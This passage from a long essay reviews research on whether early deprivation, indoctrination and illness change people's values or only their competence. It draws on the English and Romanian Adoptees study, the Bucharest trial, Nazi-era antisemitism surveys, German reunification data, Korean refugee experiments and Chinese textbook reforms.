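Many children in Romania's state institutions arrived in the first weeks of life, so unlike most of Sierra Leone's child soldiers, they had not first spent years among families and neighbours who could teach them ordinary standards of conduct. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose regime fell in December 1989, the institutions gave children too little food and hardly any individual care. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* describes children who spent their days in cots with few toys. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, cite an estimate that 40 per cent died each winter. If children learn to care about others partly by being cared for, the survivors should care less about others than children raised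 in families do.

### Victor of Aveyron and Genie

Before the Romanian studies, writers on extreme childhoods often relied on cases of so-called feral children, who had grown up with little or no human company. The best known is Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. The physician Jean Itard taught him for about five years, but Victor learned to say very little.

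Itard also tried to find out whether Victor had a sense of justice. One day, after Victor had done his lessons well, Itard pretended to be angry and dragged him towards the closet he used for punishments. Victor fought back and bit him, which Itard took as proof that the boy could tell just treatment from unjust. But Victor might have been expecting praise and bitten him out of fright, and Itard badly wanted his teaching to have worked.

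Genie was 13 when Los Angeles County authorities discovered her in 1970. Her father had kept her in a room since she was a toddler, often strapped to a chair, and beat her for making noise. She later learned many words but little grammar. Researchers mainly studied her language, so we know much less about what she cared about.

Victor and Genie may both have had disabilities from the start. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel thought that Victor had an intellectual disability, which might have been why his family abandoned him, and nobody recorded his early years. Before Genie's long confinement, a doctor suspected that she had a disability, and researchers never agreed on whether she was born with one. So even from a clear account of how they treated other people, we could learn little about what isolation does to values.

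Prior disability is a smaller confound in the Romanian evidence. The adoptees in the main British study had entered institutions at 0.34 months on average, or about ten days old, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*. Parents could not have noticed most disabilities by then. But the Romanian children had other people around them, so their cases can't show what complete isolation does.

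### Two studies

The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania between 1990 and 1992. They arrived aged between two weeks and 43 months, and most had spent nearly their whole lives in institutions. The comparison group is 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation. The fall of the regime largely determined when the Romanian children could leave, so how long they stayed did not simply reflect which children adopters preferred.

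The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. Its researchers excluded children with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes and signs of fetal alcohol damage. They then drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to remain in institutions. The children were 22 months old on average. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the researchers recruited 56 foster families and had social workers support them.

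Romanian authorities later moved most of the institutional group into families, and by age 18 only 13 of these children had never been placed with a family. More than half of the foster children had left their original foster family. The researchers still compared the children by the group to which they were randomly assigned, because those whom families chose later or kept longest may have been easier to look after. The results therefore probably understate the difference between growing up in a family and growing up in an institution.

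### What recovered and what lasted

In the British study, children who had spent less than six months in an institution mostly resembled the UK adoptees at every age. Those who had spent longer had many more problems, and the risk rose sharply between six and twelve months. But children who stayed longer were also older when they left, so the study doesn't show whether the total amount of deprivation matters or whether the second half of the first year is an especially sensitive period.

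| In early adulthood, unless stated | UK adoptees | Under 6 months | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| No qualifications beyond those usually taken at 16 | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |
| Described a good relationship with parents | 50.0% | 60.5% | 68.1% |

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found that intelligence recovered best. At age six, children who had experienced over six months of deprivation were far more likely than the UK adoptees to have an IQ below 80. By their early twenties, this difference had disappeared, but their average IQ was still about 95, compared with 103 for the other adoptees. The adult test used only two kinds of task.

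Problems with attention and overactivity lasted into adulthood, as did autism-like difficulties with communication and social interaction. On a scale of attention problems with an average of 50 and an SD of 10, the long-deprived adults scored just over 60 and the others about 50. That gap of over one SD is roughly twice the gap in IQ. At age six, anxiety and low mood were no more common in the long-deprived group than in the other groups, but by adulthood they were three to four times as common. Yet 15 of the 72 long-deprived adults whom the researchers reached had none of the main problems at any age.

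The newest follow-up of the adoptees, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of these problems can improve. It found that children who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 improved more between then and about age 23 than those who had not (β = −0.34 for attention problems, −0.29 for autism symptoms and 0.19 for IQ).

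The help may have caused part of the improvement, but children with the worst symptoms also had the most room to improve and were more likely to receive help. Before adjustment, children who had been bullied or had more family troubles also improved more in attention and autism symptoms. Bullying is unlikely to have helped them, which suggests that they improved more partly because their symptoms were worse to begin with.

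The Bucharest trial provides stronger evidence about causes. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines results from six assessments of the children between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. A negative number in the last five rows means that foster care reduced symptoms.

| Outcome | Effect of foster care (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
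| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Failure to seek or accept comfort | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Indiscriminate friendliness | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Attention problems and overactivity | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.39 SD would be about six IQ points in the general population. Most of the benefits lasted throughout childhood, and a reduction in aggression and rule-breaking appeared in adolescence. Children who entered foster care earlier had higher IQs, but the advantage of early placement on the combined cognitive and physical measures had faded by age 16. By then, children who had stayed with their original foster family were doing better than those who had moved.

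Both studies suggest that attention is harder to repair than intelligence. Overfriendliness towards strangers lessened in Bucharest but persisted in Britain, mostly because the studies used different comparison groups. The Bucharest foster children did better than children who had stayed longer in institutions, while the British adoptees did worse than people who had never lived in one. Both findings would be true if a good family repairs part of the damage.

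### Attachment and friendliness towards strangers

Foster care had its largest effect on whether children turned to a caregiver for comfort. A child with reactive attachment disorder rarely seeks comfort when hurt and barely responds when somebody offers it. Older research also suggested that institutional care harms attachment more than intelligence. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes work by Hodges and Tizard in which children who had lived in institutions had normal IQs, but most still had seriously disturbed attachments.

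The Romanian adoptees' adult relationships are more encouraging. The long-deprived group described good relationships with their parents at least as often as the UK adoptees did (see the first table). The difference could be due to chance, and people may rate their own families generously. Still, people who had never come to care about anyone would be unlikely to answer this way, so the result is some evidence that these adoptees developed benevolence towards those closest to them after a very bad start.

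Many of the same adoptees are unusually open with strangers, which clinicians call disinhibited social engagement. A child may hug a visitor, ask a stranger intrusive questions or wander off with someone they have just met. Parents reported that 21 of the 72 long-deprived adoptees still behaved in similar ways as adults. Interviewers who had never met the adoptees noticed this openness in about two fifths of those 21 and in hardly any of the less deprived adults.

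Adults who had shown this behaviour described relationships with their parents that were about as secure as those of other adoptees, although the behaviour could easily look like a lack of real affection for anyone in particular. In an institution where staff come and go, approaching every adult may be a sensible way to get attention, and some children may keep the habit once they no longer need it. A few of the adults had found sales jobs where it was useful.

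Weak self-control seems to contribute to indiscriminate friendliness. *Disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment behaviours in children* found that, among children being assessed for fetal alcohol damage, those with poorer impulse control were more likely to be overly friendly with strangers and to go off with them. Neglect after the age of two also predicted both behaviours. *Social competencies of children with disinhibited social engagement disorder* cites a study of 124 children in which attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was the only factor associated with whether the behaviour lasted. On this evidence, indiscriminate friendliness is mostly a problem of competence, though the children may also want company more, which would be a difference in motive.

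### Callous and unemotional traits

The closest evidence on this question comes from questionnaires about callous-unemotional traits, meaning reduced guilt, empathy and concern for others. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) studied 95 children from the Bucharest trial when they were nearly 13. Those who had lived in institutions scored higher on these traits than 50 children who never had. Among boys, those assigned to foster care scored lower than those who were not.

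The boys' result is the best evidence that early care affects something close to a value. The effect seemed to depend on how well caregivers had responded when a boy was upset, not on their general warmth. A plausible explanation is that a toddler whose foster mother comes when he cries learns that people should respond to distress. This resembles the explanation for why early brain injury can leave people selfish, except that children in institutions lacked the lessons rather than the ability to learn from them.

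The finding is less solid than it sounds. In *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023), average scores did not differ significantly between the two randomised groups when boys and girls were analysed together. Children assigned to remain in institutions were 7.2 times as likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's average, but probably only a handful of children scored that high. Caregivers filled in the questionnaires, and a devoted foster mother may describe a child more kindly than institutional staff would.

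In the British study, parents' ratings of the adoptees at age 15 were above the level that researchers treat as elevated, but the adoptees' ratings of themselves were not. The teenagers may have wanted to look good, or their parents may have mistaken awkwardness for coldness. The ratings were unrelated to how long a child had spent in an institution, which is a reason to doubt that deprivation alone explains them.

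At about age 23, long-deprived adoptees averaged about 25 out of 72 on the parents' version of the questionnaire, compared with 20 for the others. Pasalich and colleagues estimate 29.4 for the first group, but the averages for those with and without indiscriminate friendliness imply about 25. The gap is around half a standard deviation, similar to the gap in IQ. Almost all of it came from the long-deprived adults who were too friendly with strangers. They averaged 33, while the rest of the long-deprived group averaged 21.

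### Different values or weaker social skills

Neither the young-adult report on the British adoptees nor the 2023 analysis of the Bucharest trial includes a values questionnaire, an experiment on sharing or a test of moral judgement. A Bucharest follow-up at an average age of 22.6, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, concerns physical health. We therefore have to use the children's relationships, and what other people say about them, to infer whether the children came to value different things.

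As in frontotemporal dementia, a person who seems callous may only have trouble reading other people. If a young woman who spent two years in an institution cheerfully asks a grieving colleague about his salary, her mother could rate her as callous whether or not she cares that he is sad.

Several findings suggest that a lack of social skill is a large part of the problem. Among the long-deprived adoptees at 15, parents' ratings of callousness were correlated with autism-like difficulties, which make it harder to read a situation and to show feelings in the expected way. After adjustment for IQ and attention problems, callous traits were not significantly associated with conduct disorder, a diagnosis based on behaviour such as cruelty, theft and serious rule-breaking. If these teenagers cared less about hurting people, we would expect some of them to have hurt people more. In early adulthood,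 parents reported more conduct problems in the long-deprived group than in the UK group, but the adoptees' own reports did not show this difference.

Deprivation may also impair learning. Using data from the Bucharest trial, *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* identifies difficulty learning associations as one route from deprivation to social problems. A child who is slow to connect a remark with the hurt look that follows will keep making such remarks, even if he dislikes upsetting people.

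Lack of skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Pasalich and colleagues describe a study of 20 children with attachment problems and various histories of care. All 15 who had both attachment disorders showed significant callous traits, but none of the five who were only indiscriminately friendly did. So a child can have poor boundaries without seeming callous, and those who seem callous may be the ones who never learned to rely on anyone. Some of them may have learned to shut off unbearable feelings. If so, their concern for others could return if they felt safe.

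Severe early deprivation probably weakens social skills and attention in many children, and reduces concern for others in fewer. The deprivation began before the children could have formed this concern as a value, so those with reduced concern did not lose a value they once held.

Harsh institutions can also leave people with strong convictions about how to treat others. *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior* reports interviews with older Irish adults, some of whom had suffered abuse or neglect in childhood institutions. Some survivors traced their volunteering, activism or work in caring jobs to greater empathy, and those from institutions also spoke of rejecting harmful social values. These survivors had clearly thought about what was wrong with how adults had treated them, and had decided to act differently. But they were explaining their lives decades later, and people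 who had become bitter or withdrawn may have been less likely to take part.

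## Children schooled under Nazi and communist rule

Unlike Romania's institutions, which taught children very little, Nazi and communist schools taught ordinary skills together with political doctrine. A child can learn to read, do arithmetic and plan ahead from books that also teach contempt for Jews. Deliberate indoctrination should therefore be the most likely way to change people's values while leaving their competence intact, if that is possible.

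### Antisemitism by year of birth

Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial doctrine throughout the curriculum. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its training handbook were about race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects of this teaching half a century later, using a general social survey that asked Germans seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Their sample was 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, living in 264 towns and cities.

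Voigtländer and Voth scored each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 the most antisemitic. They classified respondents as committed antisemites for scoring 6 or 7 on all three questions about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. For a broader measure, they averaged these three answers with four others, about equal rights, shame at German crimes, having a Jewish neighbour, and a Jew marrying into the family.

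About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, more than twice the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Among everyone born outside the 1930s, the share was 3.6 per cent. After adjustment for education, sex and other characteristics, the 1930s generation's rate was 5.8 percentage points higher. Voigtländer and Voth describe this as roughly twice as likely, but adding 5.8 points to 3.6 per cent gives about 2.6 times the rate. The gap falls to 3.9 points if the comparison includes only people born before 1950. On the broader measure, the 1930s generation scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

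People born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling, so they should show a larger effect. They scored higher on the broader measure. The women were also more likely to be committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most enthusiastic young Nazis volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in unusually large numbers. In places with more antisemitic activity before and during the war, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to take part in the survey. This fits their explanation, but nobody recorded the views of the men who died.

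### What a comparison of generations cannot separate

The share of committed antisemites was highest among people born in the 1930s, which suggests that something about the years in which they grew up affected them. Age might explain why the share was higher among them than among people born in the 1950s, who were younger in any survey year. But if people simply became more antisemitic as they aged, the share should have been highest among those born in the 1910s and 1920s.

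It is harder to say that their schooling was responsible. The same children lost fathers, sheltered from bombing and went hungry under foreign occupation, and any of this might have left them looking for someone to blame. Those born in 1939 were about six when the war ended and had barely started school. Voigtländer and Voth cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader who recalled absorbing nationalist teaching at five or six, but for the youngest children, what their parents said at home may have mattered more than lessons.

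Voigtländer and Voth try to separate the effect of schooling from that of other propaganda. Towns differed in radio ownership, cinema seating and Nazi party membership, but these differences did not predict how much more antisemitic the Nazi-era generation was. They conclude by elimination that schools and youth organisations probably had the greatest effect. They could not test schooling directly because nearly every German child went to school, which left no unschooled group for comparison.

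### Where antisemitic parties had already done well

Parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme had competed in German elections since the 1890s. Just over 2 per cent of the people surveyed were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had won the least support between 1890 and 1912, compared with nearly 8 per cent in the third where they had won the most.

Growing up under the Nazis also seems to have had more effect in these places. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by 4.3 percentage points where the parties had won no votes, and by about 8.3 points where they had averaged 10 per cent of the vote.

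Sokol (2015) quotes Voth as saying that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe". The increase of 4.3 points in places where antisemitic parties had won no votes suggests that this claim is too strong. But Voigtländer and Voth counted places where no antisemitic candidate stood as having no antisemitic votes, and some of those places may have had plenty of prejudice that elections didn't reveal.

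The effect may also have outlived the pupils' generation. In towns where people born in the 1930s were most extreme, those born after 1945 were more antisemitic too, even after researchers adjusted for the old voting patterns. An earlier paper, Voigtländer and Voth's *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), found evidence that parents pass such attitudes on to their children.

### East and West Germans

Germany's division after the war allows a similar test of communist rule. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 to compare what East and West Germans wanted from the state after reunification in 1990. The survey asked whether the state or private organisations and individuals should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage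 points more likely to choose the state, depending on the question. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

By 2002 the gap had narrowed by about 4 to 7 points. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln's 2005 working paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, estimated that the two populations' views would converge completely in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years.

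That estimate now looks too optimistic. The same survey repeated the questions in 2017 and found that convergence had slowed sharply. Most of the remaining convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, East and West Germans did not move significantly closer after 2002. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap over help for the unemployed would have closed by about 2025, but the gap over help for the sick would last for 98 years after 2017. The 98-year figure is not a literal forecast, but it shows how much the original estimate depended on the rapid changes of the first few years.

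Parents seem to matter too. Among people born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families, and perhaps the elderly. Whether they were born in the east or the west made no clear difference.

NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's two possible explanations, that schools taught the virtues of communism or that people became used to a state that did a great deal. Some evidence supports the second. In 2018, East Germans in the survey answered questions about their lives under the old regime. Some said they had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990, and had neither belonged to the ruling party nor worked in a politically sensitive job. In 1997, this group had still wanted more from the state than West Germans did on four of the five questions. People who marched against the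 regime are unlikely to have fully accepted its doctrine, although some may have exaggerated their opposition thirty years later.

Some of the gap may not come from the experience of communism. Unemployment was higher in the east after reunification, and adjusting for it reduces the estimated difference by a quarter to a third. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann have pointed out that the two regions differed before Germany was divided, and that many people left the east before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But neither objection easily explains why the gap was widest among those who had lived under communism longest.

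### North Korean refugees and South Koreans

Korea was a single country until 1945, and hardly anyone has been able to move between North and South since the early 1950s. In *Do Institutions Affect Social Preferences*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2013) had 205 North Korean refugees and 246 South Korean students divide money with an anonymous partner in the dictator game. When the partner came from their own group, 4 per cent of the refugees consistently kept everything, compared with 30 per cent of the students. The refugees expressed less support than the students for private ownership, competition and a multi-party system, but about as much for free voting. Recently arrived refugees behaved similarly to those who had been in the South long enough to attend university there.

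Communism might have made the refugees more generous, but university students are an odd group to compare them with. For *A Tale of Two Koreas*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2019) recruited 161 refugees and 161 South Koreans who were not students. Some players received their money by chance, and others earned it by solving puzzles. Players in a third group also earned their own money, but it was pooled with a partner's before one of them divided the total. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's estimates.

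| Choices in which the player gave nothing | South Koreans | North Korean refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Money received by chance | 6% | 14% |
| Money the player had earned | 23% | 11% |
| Two players' earnings pooled | 10% | 5% |

In this study the refugees were, if anything, more likely than the South Koreans to keep a windfall for themselves. The clearer difference is that the South Koreans were much less generous with money they had earned than with a windfall, while the refugees were not. Choi and colleagues infer that the refugees have a different idea of property rights, which would make sense given that North Korea officially bans most private property.

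The amounts of money complicate this interpretation. Nearly 95 per cent of the refugees who earned money earned the smallest sum on offer. Refugees who got that sum by chance gave nothing in about 26 per cent of their choices, compared with 4 per cent for those who got the largest sum by chance. When the sums were equal, refugees were more generous with earned money than with a windfall. But only 17 refugees received the small windfall, too few to tell whether earning the money affected their generosity.

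The two groups also differed greatly in competence. The refugees scored 1.4 SD lower than the South Koreans on the puzzles, which were a standard test of abstract reasoning, and 24 per cent of the refugees had some higher education, compared with 82 per cent of the South Koreans. Poverty, worse schooling and unfamiliarity with such tests could all have contributed. Even if every difference in giving reflects a difference in values, the Korean experiments therefore can't show that indoctrination changes values without reducing competence.

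About 43 per cent of the refugees had done side jobs in North Korea, such as trading in markets, and they were more self-interested in the experiment than the other refugees. Trading may have taught them to look after themselves, or self-interested people may have been more likely to trade. The refugees are also unusual among North Koreans because they left.

### China's new textbooks

Nazi Germany and North Korea differ in many ways besides teaching from the societies researchers compare them with. A reform in China lets researchers study teaching more or less on its own. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years, and only for pupils starting high school. The government openly intended the books to shape pupils' political views. For *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University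 students, some of whom had used the old books and some the new.

The study used a method called difference in differences. Suppose that among pupils who started high school in 2007, trust in officials averages 3.0 in each of two provinces. Among those who started in 2008, it averages 3.3 in the province that had just switched textbooks and 3.1 in the one that had not. Trust rose by 0.1 without new books, so the books plausibly account for the other 0.2. Something else could explain the result only if it affected pupils who started in the year their province switched books but not those a year ahead of them.

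The new textbooks shifted views of government, democracy and markets by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that, on the median question, 8 per cent of students who would not otherwise have held the textbooks' view adopted it, while about 92 per cent did not.

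Two findings suggest that students were reporting what they believed rather than repeating answers they knew were approved. Their answers varied widely, and 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale. The effects were also similar among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less.

Only 18.6 per cent of invited students had replied, so the researchers later visited dormitories and surveyed 347 of those who had not. The new results were in the same direction as the original ones in 8 of 12 categories, not much better than the 6 expected by chance. However, the results for government and markets were close to the originals.

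The new books did not appear to harm students' competence. Students who had used them knew more about China's local elections, which the books discussed at length.

The government also wanted the reform to strengthen pupils' national identity and concern for the environment, but neither changed significantly, and views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction. Caring about nature is part of universalism in Schwartz's list, so it is closer to a basic value than an opinion about whether officials take bribes is. But the new textbooks contained little about the environment, so this was a weak test of whether textbooks can change such a value.

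### A changed value or a changed belief

Suppose a German school in 1938 teaches a boy that Jews are plotting to ruin Germany, and he comes to hate them because he wants his family to be safe. A boy in Sweden may care just as much about his family's safety and hate nobody. The two boys would then share a basic value but hold different beliefs. Competence includes having accurate beliefs, so on this account indoctrination damages competence even in a pupil who reasons and plans well.

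Nazi propagandists appealed to concerns that most people share. *The (moral) language of hate* sorts sentences from their propaganda by whether they invoke care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. One example for fairness reads, "Where Aryan peoples rule, order and justice increase." The propagandists evidently expected readers to want justice already, but the sentences cannot show whether readers kept this value unchanged.

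The distinction between values and beliefs fits views about the state well. A pensioner in Leipzig and a pensioner in Cologne may care equally that old people have enough to live on, but disagree about whether the government or private pensions can provide it. The German survey measured views on who should be responsible for the elderly, not how much their welfare matters to people. Similarly, two Chinese students may both want honest officials, while only one believes China already has them.

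### Whether the distinction saves the claim that values persist

The best argument for distinguishing values from specific beliefs is that the distinction leads to predictions that could have been false. If the Chinese textbooks had changed students' values, we might expect them to have affected many attitudes. If they changed only specific beliefs, the effects should stay close to what they taught. Students' trust in officials rose, but their trust in banks, charities, foreign investors and people in general did not. The distinction also helps explain why Nazi schooling had more effect where antisemitism was already common. New claims about Jews would seem more believable to a child who had heard similar ones at home.

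The same reasoning can explain the best-known German result. All three questions used to define committed antisemitism are about what Jews are like or what they have done. Someone could give the most antisemitic answers because of false beliefs, without caring any less about fairness than other people do.

The best argument against the distinction is that it makes the claim empty. Almost any persecutor can be said to value human welfare but believe that his victims are dangerous or do not count. If that means his values have persisted, a committed Nazi and the neighbour who hid a Jewish family may have had the same values. We would then be able to predict almost nothing about how someone will treat people from knowing that their values have persisted.

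This objection is strongest when the belief is about who deserves concern. Evidence can refute the factual claim "Jews control the banks", but not the view that "Jews should not have equal rights", which 21.5 per cent of the Germans surveyed leaned towards. In Schwartz's list, benevolence and universalism differ largely in whom they cover. A man who cares for his family but excludes Jews from his concern may have plenty of benevolence, but he does not fully hold universalism. Because its scope is what makes it universalism, we can't say that he holds this value intact and is merely mistaken about whom it covers.

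A factual belief can also come to function like a value. Germans born in the 1930s had decades to learn that what their teachers had told them about Jews was false. If a woman of that generation accepts every correction but still objects to having a Jewish neighbour, false beliefs no longer explain her hostility. If she instead answers each refutation with a new accusation, her hostility probably sustains her beliefs rather than resulting from them.

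The distinction therefore reconciles the claim with most of the East German and Chinese findings, but with only part of the Nazi case. How large a part is unclear, because Voigtländer and Voth's broader measure mixes beliefs about Jews with questions about equal rights, neighbours and marriage. If the 1930s generation stood out only on the questions of fact, their schooling may have left them with ordinary values and false beliefs. If they stood out just as much on equal rights, their schooling probably also narrowed the group of people whose welfare they cared about. Most were too young in 1933 to have had a settled concern for everyone, so the schools would have prevented that value from forming rather than destroyed it.

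## Whether competence changes more than values, and why values persist

The idea that competence is more easily damaged than values could mean three things. The first is that illness, injury and hardship lower competence more often than they change values. The second is that when someone behaves differently afterwards, the reason is usually a false belief or weak self-control, not a new goal. The third is that no injury or illness ever leaves a person competently pursuing wholly new ends.

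One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a disease could damage the memory of nine out of ten patients and give the tenth a new religion, which he practises sensibly for the rest of his life. This disease would lower competence far more often than it changed values, but the tenth patient would be competently pursuing a new goal.

### The ten cases side by side

| Case | Endorsed values | Motives | Competence | Reversal |
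|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Frontotemporal: many still affirm old values, a few adopt new ones. Alzheimer's: some last well into the illness | Frontotemporal: concern for others weakens. Alzheimer's: concern often survives | Planning and reading emotions suffer in one, memory and reasoning in the other | No |
| Prefrontal injury | Adults: little sign of new values. Infants: concern for others may not fully develop | Guilt and empathy weaken | Poor decisions, often with normal intelligence | Seldom |
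| Psychosis | No clear change in most people | Fear of voices, or apathy | False beliefs, poorer reasoning | Often |
| Anorexia and depression | Thinness outranks life for some; unclear in depression | Terror of eating; loss of drive | Many pass capacity tests | Often, sometimes after years |
| Dopamine drugs and addiction | Many disown the behaviour, some defend it | Strong cravings | Weaker control, poor learning from losses | Usually |
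| Psilocybin, MDMA, antidepressants | People report more concern for others, but other measures do not confirm it | More aversion to harm, or muted feelings | Little evidence of lasting loss | Varies |
| War, disaster and famine in adulthood | Small shifts, often towards security | More sharing in some places, less in others | Seldom tested | Often |
| Abduction by armed groups | Seldom measured | Fear in captivity, later hostility in some | Less schooling and literacy | Partly |
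| Romanian institutions | Not measured directly | Less concern for others in some | Lower IQ, poor attention and social skills | IQ more than attention |
| Nazi and communist schooling | Attitudes change; basic values uncertain | Lasting prejudice in some | False beliefs, ordinary skills intact | Slowly |

The evidence on values is weaker than that on competence. Researchers gave the same people a values questionnaire before and after the event only in the studies of war, the pandemic and military deployment. In most other cases, we have to infer values from interviews, relatives' reports or conduct.

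### How often harm reaches values

Disease, brain injury and early deprivation nearly always damage some part of competence, but they less often clearly change the values people endorse. For example, Miller found dramatic changes in political, social or religious values in only seven of 72 people with frontotemporal dementia, whereas trouble with planning is common enough in that disease to be one of the signs doctors look for.

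Without brain damage, values can change with no apparent loss of competence. The pandemic moved Australians towards conservation values, and new textbooks changed Chinese students' political opinions while teaching them more about local elections. There is no sign that either made people worse at reasoning or remembering. It is therefore plausible that brain damage affects competence more often than values, but this claim does not extend to threat or persuasion.

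Illness or early deprivation sometimes affects values as much as competence, or more. Frontotemporal dementia can weaken a man's concern for his wife while he still remembers their whole marriage. The Romanian adoptees who had spent longest in institutions scored about half a standard deviation lower than other adoptees in IQ, and higher by about the same amount in callous and unemotional traits. Their attention was much worse, but their intelligence had not suffered more than their concern for others.

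Some of the asymmetry also comes from counting competence as several abilities but values as one thing. Suppose that an illness has a 20 per cent chance of damaging each of five abilities (memory, reasoning, planning, self-control and accurate belief), and a 20 per cent chance of changing a person's values. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one ability suffers is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Competence would then be damaged more than three times as often as values, even though no single ability is more fragile than values. If we instead counted each of Schwartz's ten values separately, with the same risk for each, values would seem more fragile than competence.

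Duration creates a similar problem. Because values are defined as lasting, a brief disturbance can count as a loss of competence but not as a change of values. A three-week delusion meets the definition of lost competence, while three weeks of contempt for saving money during a manic episode are too short to count as a change of values.

### What lies behind changed conduct

False beliefs and loss of control explain much of the change in people's behavior. Therapy that questioned the power of the voices patients heard roughly halved the odds that they would obey the voices' harmful commands. Ms. A thought her gambling was wrong even as she drove to the casino. Alzheimer's patients got into debt because they forgot to pay their bills.

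People can keep an old value but stop being moved by it. A retired teacher may feel ashamed on Sunday that her neighbour has no dinner, yet stay in her chair. She knows all the facts, is not giving in to temptation and has not acquired a new goal. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, adults with ventromedial injuries and people with severe depression often seem to be in a similar position, though many of them feel less shame. False belief and loss of control therefore do not explain every change in these patients' conduct. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that new goals are seldom the reason conduct changes after illness or injury.

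Anorexia is the most serious exception to the weaker claim. Some patients understand and accept the risk of death, and refuse food because thinness matters more to them. The word "usually" is also hard to defend, because nobody has taken a representative sample of people whose conduct changed and worked out the cause in each case. Even in the trial of therapy for commanding voices, it is unclear how much of the effect came from changed beliefs.

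Researchers could estimate the proportions by offering different kinds of help in turn. Someone could write out the recipe for the teacher and telephone her on Sunday morning. If she then cooks, she had lost the ability to plan the meal. If she still sits and wishes she wanted to get up, her motive has weakened. If she says she no longer sees why she should feed the man next door, and repeats this a month later, her values have probably changed.

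### New ends after an injury

A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that no injury or illness leads anyone to pursue wholly new ends competently, and there are several candidates. The woman with frontotemporal dementia who became devoted to positivity wrote a book about it, although she had some trouble with planning. Some women with anorexia pursue thinness with great skill for years and pass every part of a capacity test.

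The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a clearer case in *Musicophilia* (2007). In 1994 lightning struck Tony Cicoria, a 42-year-old surgeon who had never cared much for classical music. Within weeks he craved piano music. He taught himself to play, began to compose, and got up at four in the morning to practise before work. His competence was clearly intact, but music had become one of the main aims of his life.

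It is less certain that a brain injury gave Cicoria this aim. A brain scan showed nothing wrong, and he had felt himself leave his body when the lightning hit. He came to believe he had survived for the sake of the music. A man who narrowly escapes death and looks for a reason he survived may take up a new vocation without any change to his brain. But the claim was about injury and illness in general, and an injury did set off his change.

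The claim is probably false if it is read strictly enough to be testable, though counterexamples seem to be rare. A defender could reply that Cicoria's aim was not wholly new, since he had taken a few piano lessons as a child. But one can say something like this about anybody. The woman devoted to positivity presumably liked cheerfulness before, and a patient who starves herself may always have wanted to excel. If every new aim counts as a form of an old one, no case could refute the claim.

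### Noise in the measurements

Researchers usually score competence by how well people perform, but they mostly learn about values by asking. If values questionnaires are noisier than cognitive tests, values will seem to change less than they do. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show by how much. Random noise does not shift a group's average, but it spreads out the individual scores and so enlarges the standard deviation, which is the unit of comparison. As a result:

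observed difference = true difference × √reliability

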